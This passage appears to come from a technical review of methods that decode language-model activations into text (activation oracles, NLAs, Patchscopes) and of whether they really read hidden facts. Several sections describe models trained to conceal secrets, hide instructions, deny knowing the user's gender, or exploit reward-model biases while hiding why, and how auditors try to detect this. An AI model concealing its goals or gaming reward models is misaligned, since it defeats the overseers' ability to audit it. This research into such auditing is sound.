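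On the invented version, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model, both decoding methods scored zero on every attribute. Yet the target model had learned many of the facts. When the researchers prompted it with phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it recalled from 50% of the answers for board games to 92% for music genres. The results with Ministral were the same, except for one accidental match inside a longer word.

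The table gives the scores on the other two versions. "Text only" is the input-only baseline. The last column shows how the decoder's answers about the shuffled target model score against the correlated facts, which that model was never taught.

| Attribute | Correlated, text only | Correlated, trained decoder | Shuffled, text only | Shuffled, trained decoder | Shuffled target, marked against correlated facts |
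|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The names alone, rather than what the target model learned, seem to account for the decoder's success. Its 0.72 on countries is twice the text-only score, but it named the same countries even more often, 94% of the time, when the target model had learned that these people came from somewhere else. Food was the only attribute on which the decoder did better with the target model that had learned the correlated facts, and the difference was only 0.02.

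Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder relied on its own knowledge of which names are common in which countries. But the target model had the same knowledge before fine-tuning and may still have associated "Mohammad Aziz" with Pakistan, so the decoder could have read that association from the activations. Either way, it wasn't reporting the facts from the biographies.

Patchscopes seemed to do better than the trained decoder on the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. But it had its usual 32 attempts at each question. An ordinary Llama model given the same number of attempts and no activations scored 0.19 on both.

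### When the decoder knows the facts

Li and colleagues next trained the decoder on some of the invented facts. They created a larger fantasy world of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The target model learned about all 200 people and the decoder about 160 of them, and the researchers tested the decoder on the other 40. In a separate experiment, they paired a decoder that had learned the fantasy facts with a target model that had not. Averaged over the six attributes, the scores were:

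| What the target model had learned | What the decoder had learned | Trained decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 72 invented people | Nothing about the fantasy world | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All 200 people | 160 people, not including those in the test | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about the fantasy world | The fantasy facts | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Decoders did succeed once they had trained on the same kind of facts as the target model, which Li and colleagues attribute to the overlap in the two models' knowledge. But the 40 test people were new to the decoder, so it had learned the possible answers, such as the names of the fantasy countries, without learning the particular facts it was asked for. With ten options, a random guess is right about 10% of the time. Knowing the options may also have let the decoder name something it could already detect in the activations.

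The experiment with the untrained target model makes this second possibility less likely. That model had not been trained on any text about the fantasy people, so its activations could not contain their favourite foods, yet the decoder scored about as high as before. It probably recovered the names from the activations and supplied the facts itself. Li and colleagues say that a faithful decoder would have scored zero here. A fairer baseline is about 0.10 for a decoder that can guess from the ten options, and higher for Patchscopes because it gets extra attempts. The trained decoder's 0.27 is still well above 0.10.

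This experiment is also the most direct control for a decoder's own knowledge. The researcher keeps the decoder and the prompts the same but replaces the fine-tuned target model with one that lacks the facts. Only the drop in accuracy is evidence that the decoder read those facts from the activations. Running the decoder without activations, as Jakkli and colleagues did for censored topics, is a weaker check because it misses facts that the decoder recalls only after recovering a name from the activations.

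### Were the facts readable?

Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict each attribute from the target model's activations. It averaged 0.25 on the 40 test people, about the same as the trained decoder. If the best possible reader would score only 0.25, the decoders did poorly mainly because the activations contain little information about the attributes.

But this probe was probably far from the best possible one. It was trained on 160 people, about 16 for each of the ten labels, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. The test set had only 40 people, so a score of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.07. We therefore can't tell whether the facts were missing from the activations or the probe had too few examples to find them.

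The facts may have been missing from the activations. A model can process "My name is Gravos Brixuna" without retrieving Gravos's favourite drink. The researchers chose this prompt because it was unlike the training texts and gave no method an advantage, but it may also have done little to trigger recall in the target model. Completing a prompt that ends in "Gravos Brixuna's favourite drink is" would require the fact. Researchers could then score the decoder only on facts that the target model goes on to output, which would separate the decoder's failures from the target model's.

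### Activation oracles on fine-tuned models

Karvonen and colleagues obtained better results with activation oracles. They trained each oracle only on activations from an original model, then applied the oracle to fine-tuned copies of that model without training it further, so it had no opportunity to learn the new facts. Their tests differ in how well they rule out text inversion and guessing.

The researchers rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with biographies of 100 people and asked the oracle open-ended questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" On the three open-weight models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained decoder and about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35% with every training mixture they used.

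The prompt contains only a name, and shuffling makes the name useless as a clue. But shuffling doesn't change how common each answer is, so an oracle that always answered "football" would still be right about everyone whose favourite sport is football. Karvonen and colleagues compare the oracle with untrained and less trained versions, but an untrained version might do worse simply because it often fails to give a clear answer. Running the same oracle on the original model, with the same names, would show how much of the 14% comes from guessing common answers. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 35%, because many answers apply to only three to five of the 100 people.

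The target models also had trouble using these facts to answer yes-or-no questions. They answered only about 55% of them correctly, where chance is 50%, compared with over 80% of open-ended questions. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on yes-or-no questions than the target models they were reading. The oracles may have found information that the target models could not use in that format, but they had also been trained on hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no questions, which could have helped.

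**Secret words.** Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to hint at a different word without saying it. The researchers saved activations while each copy processed a prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and asked the oracle for the secret word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals).

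This design controls for text inversion well, because all twenty copies read the same prompts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points out that an oracle without activations would receive identical input for every secret word, so it could be right at most one time in twenty. The same limit applies to an oracle that recovers the prompt perfectly but reads nothing else. In the paper's tests of four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each, accuracy ranged from 22% to 43%. This is strong evidence that oracles can read a fact that exists only in a model's weights.

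The control is weaker when the activations come from the target model's replies, because a hint in the reply, such as one about the moon, may be enough to identify the secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that an oracle recovered 93% of secret words from activations on such hints. Recovery remained strong when the same models wrote controlled or uninformative text, so the hints don't fully explain it.

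**User gender.** The target model was fine-tuned to answer as if the user were a man or as if the user were a woman, while denying that it knew the user's gender. The researchers prompted the target model with "What gender do you have on file for me?", which gives no clue, and told the oracle to answer only "Male" or "Female". Torrielli and colleagues describe the oracle as almost always correct. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%, so the oracle must have detected some effect of the fine-tuning. But the oracle was told which trait to look for, and an auditor searching for an unknown trait could not tell it that.

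**Hidden instructions.** In this test, Llama-3.3-70B receives an extra instruction written in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Fine-tuning taught the model to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method.

This secret can be recovered from the prompt alone, because base64 is a public and reversible encoding, although Karvonen and colleagues write that none of their secrets can be. The oracle received the activations of every token, and inverters given that much can reproduce text almost word for word. The oracle could therefore have recovered the encoded string and decoded it with abilities it shares with the target model. It seems more likely that it read the meaning after the target model had decoded the string, because activation decoders tend to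 recover the gist of a text better than exact strings, and one wrong character can garble a decoded message. The test doesn't distinguish these two explanations. Even if the second is right, the oracle read something the target model computed from its input, not a fact stored in its weights.

**Differences between models.** The last test tries to remove the text from the activations. Let f(X, W) be the activation for prompt X in a model with weights W. If W′ are the weights after fine-tuning, the oracle receives

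f(X, W′) − f(X, W)

If an activation were the sum of one part that depended on the text and another that depended on fine-tuning, subtracting one model's activation from the other's on the same text would remove the first part exactly. Real models are not additive, so the difference may still depend on the text, but subtraction should remove much of what the two models share.

The researchers fine-tuned each of two models to give bad advice on finance, extreme sports or medicine, which produced six target models. They took the difference over the first ten tokens of a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. If the oracle mentions financial advice, it can't have got that from the prompt.

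The reported scores are weaker evidence about the oracle than this design suggests. An AI agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions, in most settings also talked to both models, and then wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. These hypotheses averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means identifying roughly the right topic. An earlier method for reading activation differences did equally well, and agents that could only talk to the models scored slightly lower. The agent with the oracle's descriptions could have discovered the topic through conversation, so only its small lead over the conversation-only agents is evidence for the oracle.

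### Why PersonaQA and the oracle tests disagree

The two groups' results are closer than they appear. Li and colleagues found zero accuracy on the invented version of PersonaQA, which Karvonen and colleagues did not use. On the shuffled version, Li and colleagues' trained decoder averaged about 3.5%, compared with 14% for the oracles.

Training explains some of this gap, but how much the training data matters depends on the model and the task. Li and colleagues trained their decoder only on Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts. Karvonen and colleagues used a broader mixture, which greatly improved their Qwen3-8B oracle on both biographies and secret words. But Pan and colleagues' questions alone were nearly enough for the secret-keeping tests on Gemma, and the choice of training data made little difference to the biography scores for Claude Haiku 3.5.

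The prompts may also matter. Both groups used "My name is" followed by a name. Karvonen and colleagues had fine-tuned their target models to answer user messages such as "Name: Maria Silva" with a biography of that person. "My name is" resembles that format, so it could lead such a model to start retrieving the facts for the biography. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a prompt unlike their training texts. Neither group tested this explanation.

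Scoring accounts for a smaller part of the difference. Li and colleagues averaged over layers 1 to 15, while Karvonen and colleagues used a layer halfway through the model and found that the earliest layers gave much worse results. Including weak layers in the average could lower the scores on the shuffled version, but it can't explain the zeros on the invented version, because an average of zero means practically no layer produced a correct answer.

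Unfamiliar words better explain those zeros. To answer "Zephyrball", a decoder has to spell out a word that was not in its training data, whereas the secret words are common ones such as "moon" and "gold". Running an activation oracle on the invented version would show whether broader training helps a decoder produce unfamiliar words.

Secret words are also easier to decode than biographies because each secret-word model has only one secret, which is relevant whenever someone plays the game with it. A model trained on 100 biographies has 600 facts, each relevant only when someone asks about the person it describes. Fine-tuning for a single secret may leave a trace that is unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat, but the facts an auditor wants to find could still leave much weaker traces.

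### Auditing a model with a decoder built from it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a more realistic hidden trait. Their target model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to seek high scores from reward models, which grade its answers during training. Its training data included fabricated documents about an Oxford study that lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. An AI agent then had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

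Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the reply. The descriptions identified the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases" and, on some prompts, mentioned the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Earlier researchers had succeeded with them only when the sparse autoencoder's training data included the fabricated documents.

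Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on generic text without those documents, but they started its decoder from the target model, so the decoder's weights already contained the fabricated study. If the decoder recovered only that a recipe contained chocolate, it could have produced the list of biases from its own weights. Li and colleagues' decoder combined recovered text with stored knowledge in the same way to describe people unknown to the target model. The comparison with sparse autoencoders is also less informative, because they did not start with the target model's knowledge.

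One result suggests that the activations did matter. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle of the network but not later. If the decoder had recalled the study whenever it recognised one of the biases, we would expect it to mention reward models at both layers. But the NLAs for the two layers were trained separately and could have learned to describe the same behaviour differently.

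Replacing the target model would be a more direct test. The researchers could run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, using text that includes a chocolate recipe. If known reward-model biases still appeared in the output, they must be coming from the NLA's own weights. The researchers could also initialize an NLA from ordinary Haiku and apply it to the misaligned model. If the Oxford study appeared in that NLA's output, the information would have to come from the activations. A failure might only mean that the decoder lacked the necessary concepts, as with "Zephyrball".

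Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report neither test for this audit. They mention that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. Both tests should therefore be practical.

An auditor may not care which explanation is right. The decoder is a copy of the suspect model, so if it reveals what its own weights contain, the auditor has still found the hidden trait. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as NLA training eliciting the model's latent knowledge. But one would normally interpret an NLA's description of that reply as showing that the suspect model was thinking about reward models while writing the recipe, and the description is weak evidence of that if it came from the decoder's own weights.

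### How far to trust a single answer

An oracle that can read a secret word may still get most of its answers wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. Torrielli and colleagues therefore tested ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. An estimate is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

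Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. On Gemma-2-9B it wrote "100" almost every time, and on Qwen3.6-27B it gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers than to its right ones. A better method is to ask the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. For free-form answers, this was the most reliable method across the four oracles, and five known secret words were enough to choose how much randomness to use.

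Bauer and colleagues use the same idea as a filter, which they call consensus sampling. Without it, their oracle found the secret word 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. The filter discarded about three in five of the correct answers and nearly all the wrong ones.

Agreement across an oracle's repeated answers measures how stable the answer is, but doesn't show where it came from. Agreement helps identify correct answers about secret words because the oracle has no stored answer to give, so its wrong guesses tend to vary. But a decoder that recovers the name Mohammad Aziz and assumes he comes from Pakistan could give that answer twenty times out of twenty, even when the target model has learned that he comes from France. An oracle calibrated on secret words may therefore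 not be as reliable on questions it can answer from its own knowledge.

If the auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works better than asking free-form questions. Torrielli and colleagues had the oracle score each of the 20 candidate words and took the most probable. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and on every oracle at least 90% of the most confident half of the answers were correct. Nearly all the wrong free-form answers had named none of the candidates and had instead used words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the oracle's own question or the target model's prompt.

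Scoring the candidates also recovered words missing from the oracle's free-form answers. In roughly half of the samples, none of the twenty answers contained the secret word, yet the oracle ranked it first in 23% to 30% of those cases, compared with 5% by chance. A decoder's failure to mention something therefore does not prove that the information is absent. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that probes could detect a secret word inside an oracle that failed to name it.

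## Intermediate results that the input never states

Researchers put secret words and invented biographies into a model for a test, but an auditor usually wants to know what an ordinary model works out as it reads, such as the sum in the middle of a calculation, the entity that links the two halves of a question, or the rhyme planned for the next line. These values make better targets than anything the text states, because even a perfect copy of the text would not contain them. But a correct answer still doesn't show that the decoder read the value from the activations, because a decoder that recovers the problem can solve it and will usually get the same value.

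The decoder even has an advantage over the target model in solving the problem. The target model has to find the value in a single pass through its layers, while the decoder writes its answer token by token and can work through intermediate steps as it writes.

### Reading the value or solving the problem again

Suppose the prompt is "(6 + 7) × 3 =" and the target model has to answer at once. A researcher saves the activation at the equals sign and asks a decoder for the sum in brackets. The decoder might read the sum from the activation. It might also recover the problem and add 6 and 7 itself, or recover the problem along with the answer the target model is about to give, and divide that answer by 3. If the target model makes no mistake, all of these methods give 13. If it makes one, they can give different numbers:

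| Target model's sum, then its answer | Decoder reads the sum | Decoder solves the problem again | Decoder works back from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, then 39 (correct) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 14, then 42 (wrong sum) | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 13, then 36 (wrong product) | 13 | 13 | 12 |

A good test needs cases where the model adds wrongly, to distinguish reading the sum from solving the problem again, and cases where it multiplies wrongly, to distinguish reading the sum from working back from the answer. But the researcher sees only the final answer. A model that answers 42 may have added wrongly, or it may have held 13 and multiplied wrongly, so the researcher needs another way to find out what the sum was.

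A model can also hold the right value but give the wrong answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's activations while the model added three-digit numbers. In the last few layers, the probes predicted the first digit of the model's own answer about 92% of the time. They did about as well on the first digit of the correct answer, although the model got roughly half of the sums wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a task with competing candidate answers. When the model chose a wrong candidate, a probe still identified the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

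If the target model answers 42 and the decoder reports 13, the decoder may have solved the problem itself or may have read a 13 that the model failed to use. A report of 14 is more informative, though a decoder that began as a copy of the target model may make the same mistake when it adds 6 and 7. Giving the decoder the problem as text would show how often it makes that mistake.

### The same few numbers for every problem

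The experiments that tested activation oracles on backtracking and censored topics also included arithmetic. The target model had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer from activations that preceded it. The oracle received activations from the whole prompt in one condition and from only the formatting tokens that open the reply in another. It kept giving the same numbers, with "10" and "12" coming up for every problem, whether the correct answer was −8369 or 138.

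The oracle had activations from the whole prompt, which should have let it recover the problem and attempt the calculation, so it seems to have failed to solve the problem as well as to read the answer. The researchers caution that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates but not first. The answer may also have been missing from the activations, which came from halfway through the model. A probe trained on the same activations would show whether they contained the answer.

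Bauer and colleagues include number prediction in their benchmark, but the numbers to predict are those in the equation, which appear in the text. Another of their tests comes closer to computed content: the oracle must predict how the target model would answer a multiple-choice question if its reasoning were interrupted and it had to respond immediately. An oracle that can answer the question correctly can often get this right by giving its own answer, so the informative items are those the target model would get wrong.

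### Competition mathematics

A 2026 evaluation posted on the forum LessWrong tested whether NLAs can reveal a model's reasoning when it solves a maths problem without writing out any steps. It covered the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and used about 900 competition problems, roughly two-thirds from US middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school ones. The target model saw ten examples, then the problem stated five times, and had to answer immediately. Repeating the problem slightly improved the model's accuracy. The NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 then graded each description on whether it revealed the problem, the method, the intermediate values, the model's answer and a coherent path to that answer. When the answer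 was wrong, they also looked for the mistake in the description.

Most of the problems were too hard to answer this way. Gemma got 15% right and Llama 18%. The evaluators therefore concentrated on the 123 easiest, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that a typical entrant in the AIME, a US contest for strong high-school students, could solve each of these within a minute. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of them right.

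The evaluators compared each NLA's reconstruction with a constant vector, the average activation over a sample of the problems. The prompts are so similar that activations at the same position don't differ much. The constant is therefore already fairly close to the actual activation, and an NLA can beat it only by capturing small differences. On the 39 easy problems that Qwen answered correctly, the NLA's reconstruction was closer than the constant for only 10.

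Much of this error was a single offset shared by all the problems. Once the evaluators corrected for it, the NLA beat the constant on more than three-quarters of Qwen's activations, so its descriptions distinguished one problem from another. But when the evaluators changed only a key number in a problem, the reconstructions showed almost no trace of the change. An NLA can explain most of the variance across ordinary web text and still fail to capture differences as small as those between two calculations.

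Some descriptions contained parts of a solution. When Gemma was asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description mentioned the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. Another problem asked how many bottles of water 12 boys and 3 leaders would need at three bottles each. The description gave the intermediate total of 15, but not how Gemma had reached it. These were among the better cases. Descriptions often included irrelevant methods and numbers too, and they rarely gave coherent reasoning leading to the answer. Gemma's answer often appeared among several other numbers, with nothing to identify it as the answer.

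The NLA's descriptions contained even a doubtful indication of the mistake for only 3% of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, and a fairly clear one for only 2. One of those two problems asks for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma's was 561. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, the smallest of which is 561.

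The NLA's description fits the error well, but so would a guess based on the problem and the wrong answer. Opus 4.7 easily identified the mistake from those two alone. When the evaluators gave Gemma the same information and asked it to make up a description, it mentioned "Carmichael" in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all of Gemma's mistakes, Opus's guesses about what went wrong were definitely the same with and without the NLA's description 61% of the time.

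The evaluators could not rule out that NLAs invent these hints from guesses at the problem and the output, much as a decoder could get 14 by dividing 42 by 3. In support of this, they found that real descriptions reconstructed the activation no better than invented ones reasonably could, and that coherent reasoning was more common before correct answers, which are easier to justify after the fact. But the descriptions usually restated the problem too poorly for anyone to solve it from the restatement, so the intermediate values may have come from the activation, unless the decoder had recovered more of the problem than it wrote down.

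Some of the low scores may not be due to failures of the NLAs. If the model guesses, there is no reasoning for the NLA to decode. The answer may also form only after the layer that the NLA reads. In a small test, probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time.

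The evaluators also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B and found much clearer evidence that the decoder was solving the problems itself. Given activations from the problem's tokens, the oracle wrote a solution even when the target model got the answer completely wrong. Given later activations, it often wrote a fluent solution to a different problem, sometimes with the same final answer, and some of these solutions misled the graders.

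Bazzani and Mossing use a more lenient maths test. Qwen3-8B answers 4,913 problems without showing its working, and the NLA describes the activation at the colon after "Answer". A judge that sees the problem and Qwen's answer gives credit if any of five descriptions mentions a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula, which relates a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. A decoder could get credit by recovering only that the problem is about roots. The judge can't check whether Qwen used the method, so the early rise in this score during training is weak evidence that NLAs learn to read Qwen's working.

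### Changing the intermediate result

Researchers can learn what information the target model holds by changing its activations. In an early attempt, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes on two-step questions, moving the activation from the end of the first step into a prompt for the second. This corrected some answers that the model otherwise got wrong, but the layers that ran after the patch could have finished the first step.

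In a cleaner case, recounted by Šekrst and Geld, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Although the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, the model itself produced the answer, so the swap is good evidence that the model represents the state and uses that representation.

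The experiment involved no activation decoder, so it isn't evidence for any decoder's output. But it creates the condition required in the arithmetic example, a known intermediate value that differs from the one the text implies. After the swap, the sentence still contains "Dallas", so a decoder that solves the problem again should answer "Texas", while one that reads the activation should answer "California". The activation should come from a layer where the answer has not yet formed, so that the decoder can't infer "California" from "Sacramento".

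In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers made many such swaps using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes to an activation affect the final layer, averaged the effects over a thousand prompts, and stored the result as a matrix J. If W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores, the lens gives an earlier activation h the scores

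W × norm(J × h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. Each word in the vocabulary thereby gets its own direction in activation space, and the researchers can exchange two words' directions while leaving the rest of the activation alone. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

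The direction for "spider" might include some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

They also swapped a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme.

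An intermediate value can be easy to read in one place while the model uses it in another. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", with 1,038 different cities in place of X. Replacing the part of the activation that represents the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs at the city's last token, but in none at the prompt's last token. Replacing the whole activation at the prompt's last token also had no effect through layer 20. Yet from layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the country from that token with 92% to 100% accuracy. A decoder that reads "France" there may therefore be right about what the activation contains without showing how the model reached "Paris".

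### What an edited description tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues create their interventions by editing the decoder's description. When they changed the couplet's rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's description, they also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Steering with this edit changed the rhyme about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

The result shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, and that the reconstructor turns "mouse" into a vector that moves the rhyme in the right direction. It doesn't show how the decoder produced "rabbit". A decoder that recovered "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" could easily guess the rhyme, and the edit would probably have worked just as well if "rabbit" were a guess. The researchers also acknowledge that the vector may simply make "mouse" more likely, since the edited description contains that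 word.

A stricter test replaces the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. In Opus, the plan may be at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

The reward experiment avoids the problem of naming the desired output. The system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, although it always gave an odd one without the formula. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and averaged the resulting vectors. Steering with this average produced more odd answers than a random vector did, and every answer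 was still a number. The model's tendency to give even numbers is fragile, since it depends on the size of the reward and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

Here the intervention provides evidence about the state but almost none about whether the decoder reads computed content, because the reward for even numbers is stated in the prompt. It also doesn't clearly show that the model came to represent even numbers as penalized. The model gives odd numbers when the prompt has no reward formula, so a vector that only erased the reward would have a similar effect. One could check this by making the same edit while the prompt asks for an even number and the formula still rewards even numbers. If the vector only erased the reward, the model should still give the requested even number, but if the model had come to represent a penalty, it should give odd numbers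 more often.

For the rigged calculator, the supporting evidence came from attribution graphs, not from an edited description. The graphs confirm that the model had worked out 491 in advance. But 491 is the correct answer, so a decoder that re-solved the problem would have given the same account as one that read the model's result. A problem the model had precomputed wrongly would have distinguished the two.

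The competition-maths evaluation shows why steering needs good controls. The evaluators edited the description of the Carmichael mistake to describe Gemma as looking for a power of two with composite neighbours. Steering with the difference corrected Gemma's answer, but vectors made for other problems also corrected Gemma 17% of the time, so the correction is not strong evidence that the description had found the cause of the error. Among 65 mistakes chosen because they looked correctable, a problem's own vector corrected 11, and a vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10.

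Disturbing the activation seems to be enough to make Gemma give the right answer in some of these cases, perhaps because the answer was already present in a weaker form, as Sun and colleagues' results suggest. A random vector is the minimum control, because it shows what any disturbance of that size does. A vector from another problem is a stricter control, because it comes from the same reconstructor and the same kind of edit, and differs only in the content of the edit. These controls matter less when the predicted change is more specific. Many disturbances might turn a wrong answer into the right one or an even number into an odd one, but few would make a couplet about a carrot end in "mouse".

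### Limiting what the decoder can solve

One way to prevent a reader from solving the problem is to use a linear probe, which can't compute every function of two stored bits, as the XOR example showed. Sun and colleagues checked whether their probes were doing the addition. At layer 5, more flexible probes recovered the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could predict the sum well only in much deeper layers. If the probes were adding, they should have predicted the sum well as soon as the digits were available. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since deeper layers may store the digits in a form that makes addition easier. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum.

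A linear probe trained to read a computed value can still be reading the inputs instead. Shalev Merin took questions containing a number, made ten versions of each that differed only in the number's last digit, and trained a probe on the differences. In the model Ouro-1.4B, this probe identified the digit at the end of the prompt 92% to 97% of the time, against a chance rate of 10%. Even irrelevant numbers and colour words left such traces. A probe for a sum may therefore be using traces of the numbers being added. For example, whether two digits add up to more than 9 is a linear function of the digits.

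Shalev Merin addresses this confound by changing the operation in a word problem while keeping the numbers the same. In one version someone gives a girl more stickers, and in the other someone takes some away. If the model computes the intermediate result, its activations should reflect the sum more strongly in the first version and the difference more strongly in the second. Ouro-1.4B showed this pattern, but only slightly. After removing the traces of the inputs and the answer, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variance in the addition problems and the difference explained 0.4%. In the subtraction problems, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%. Interventions did not settle whether the model used the value. This test suits probes better than language model decoders, because a decoder that recovers the word "gave" or "took" will also change its answer to match.

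The order in which values appear could serve as a test for decoders. When Claude Opus 4.5 completes "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens shows no sign of 21, 42 or 49 in the first third of the model. Then 21 reaches the top of the ranking, 42 follows about eight layers later (counting the whole model as 100 layers), and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments found the same order. The lens applies the same fixed matrix to every activation in a layer, so it can't do the calculation itself.

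A decoder that reads these values should report 21 at an earlier layer than 42. A decoder that instead solves the problem again could report all three as soon as it can recover the problem, which may be well before the target model has computed anything. In the competition-maths evaluation, on a question about the diagonals of an octagon, Gemma's NLA consistently mentioned the formula from layer 38 and the answer, 20, from layer 39. That gap is only one layer, and NLAs work only near the layer they were trained on, so a full comparison would need decoders trained for many layers.

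Linear tools can also miss intermediate results. The tuned lens learns to match the model's output and tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. A value missing from the Jacobian lens may still be in the activation. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* points out that this lens only approximates the space in which the model reasons, and that the model doesn't always use that space.

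*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to propose answers but not to choose among them. The model suggests concepts that might link the two steps of a question, using both the question and hints from a lens. The method then turns each suggestion into a vector and ranks the suggestions by how well they match the activation. For example, "black hole" is the expected intermediate concept when the answer is "event horizon". Across 2,400 such prompts and five models, the right concept reached the top ten 54.5% of the time with the better of two lenses. The model can put a concept on the list by solving the question, but the concept's rank depends on the activation. The prompt's own words could still favour the right concept, because an activation that reflects "gravity" and "trap light" may resemble "black hole" whether or not it represents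 that concept. Adding wrong concepts that fit the same words to the list would test this.

The simplest approach would be to use problems that the decoder can't solve, but few such problems exist when the decoder is a copy of the target model and can write out its working. A weaker decoder might solve fewer problems, but it might also be worse at reading activations, as Ministral was with Llama's activations.

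Researchers could instead teach the target model an operation that the decoder has never seen. Suppose a ★ b means the remainder when 3a + b is divided by 7, so 2 ★ 5 is 4. A decoder that recovers "2 ★ 5" perfectly can only guess among the seven possible results. If the prompt asked for (2 ★ 5) + 1, the decoder could still work back to 4 from the target model's answer of 5. If the prompt asks only whether 2 ★ 5 is even, the answer "yes" narrows the result to 0, 2, 4 or 6, so a decoder that recovers both the question and the answer will name the right value about a quarter of the time.
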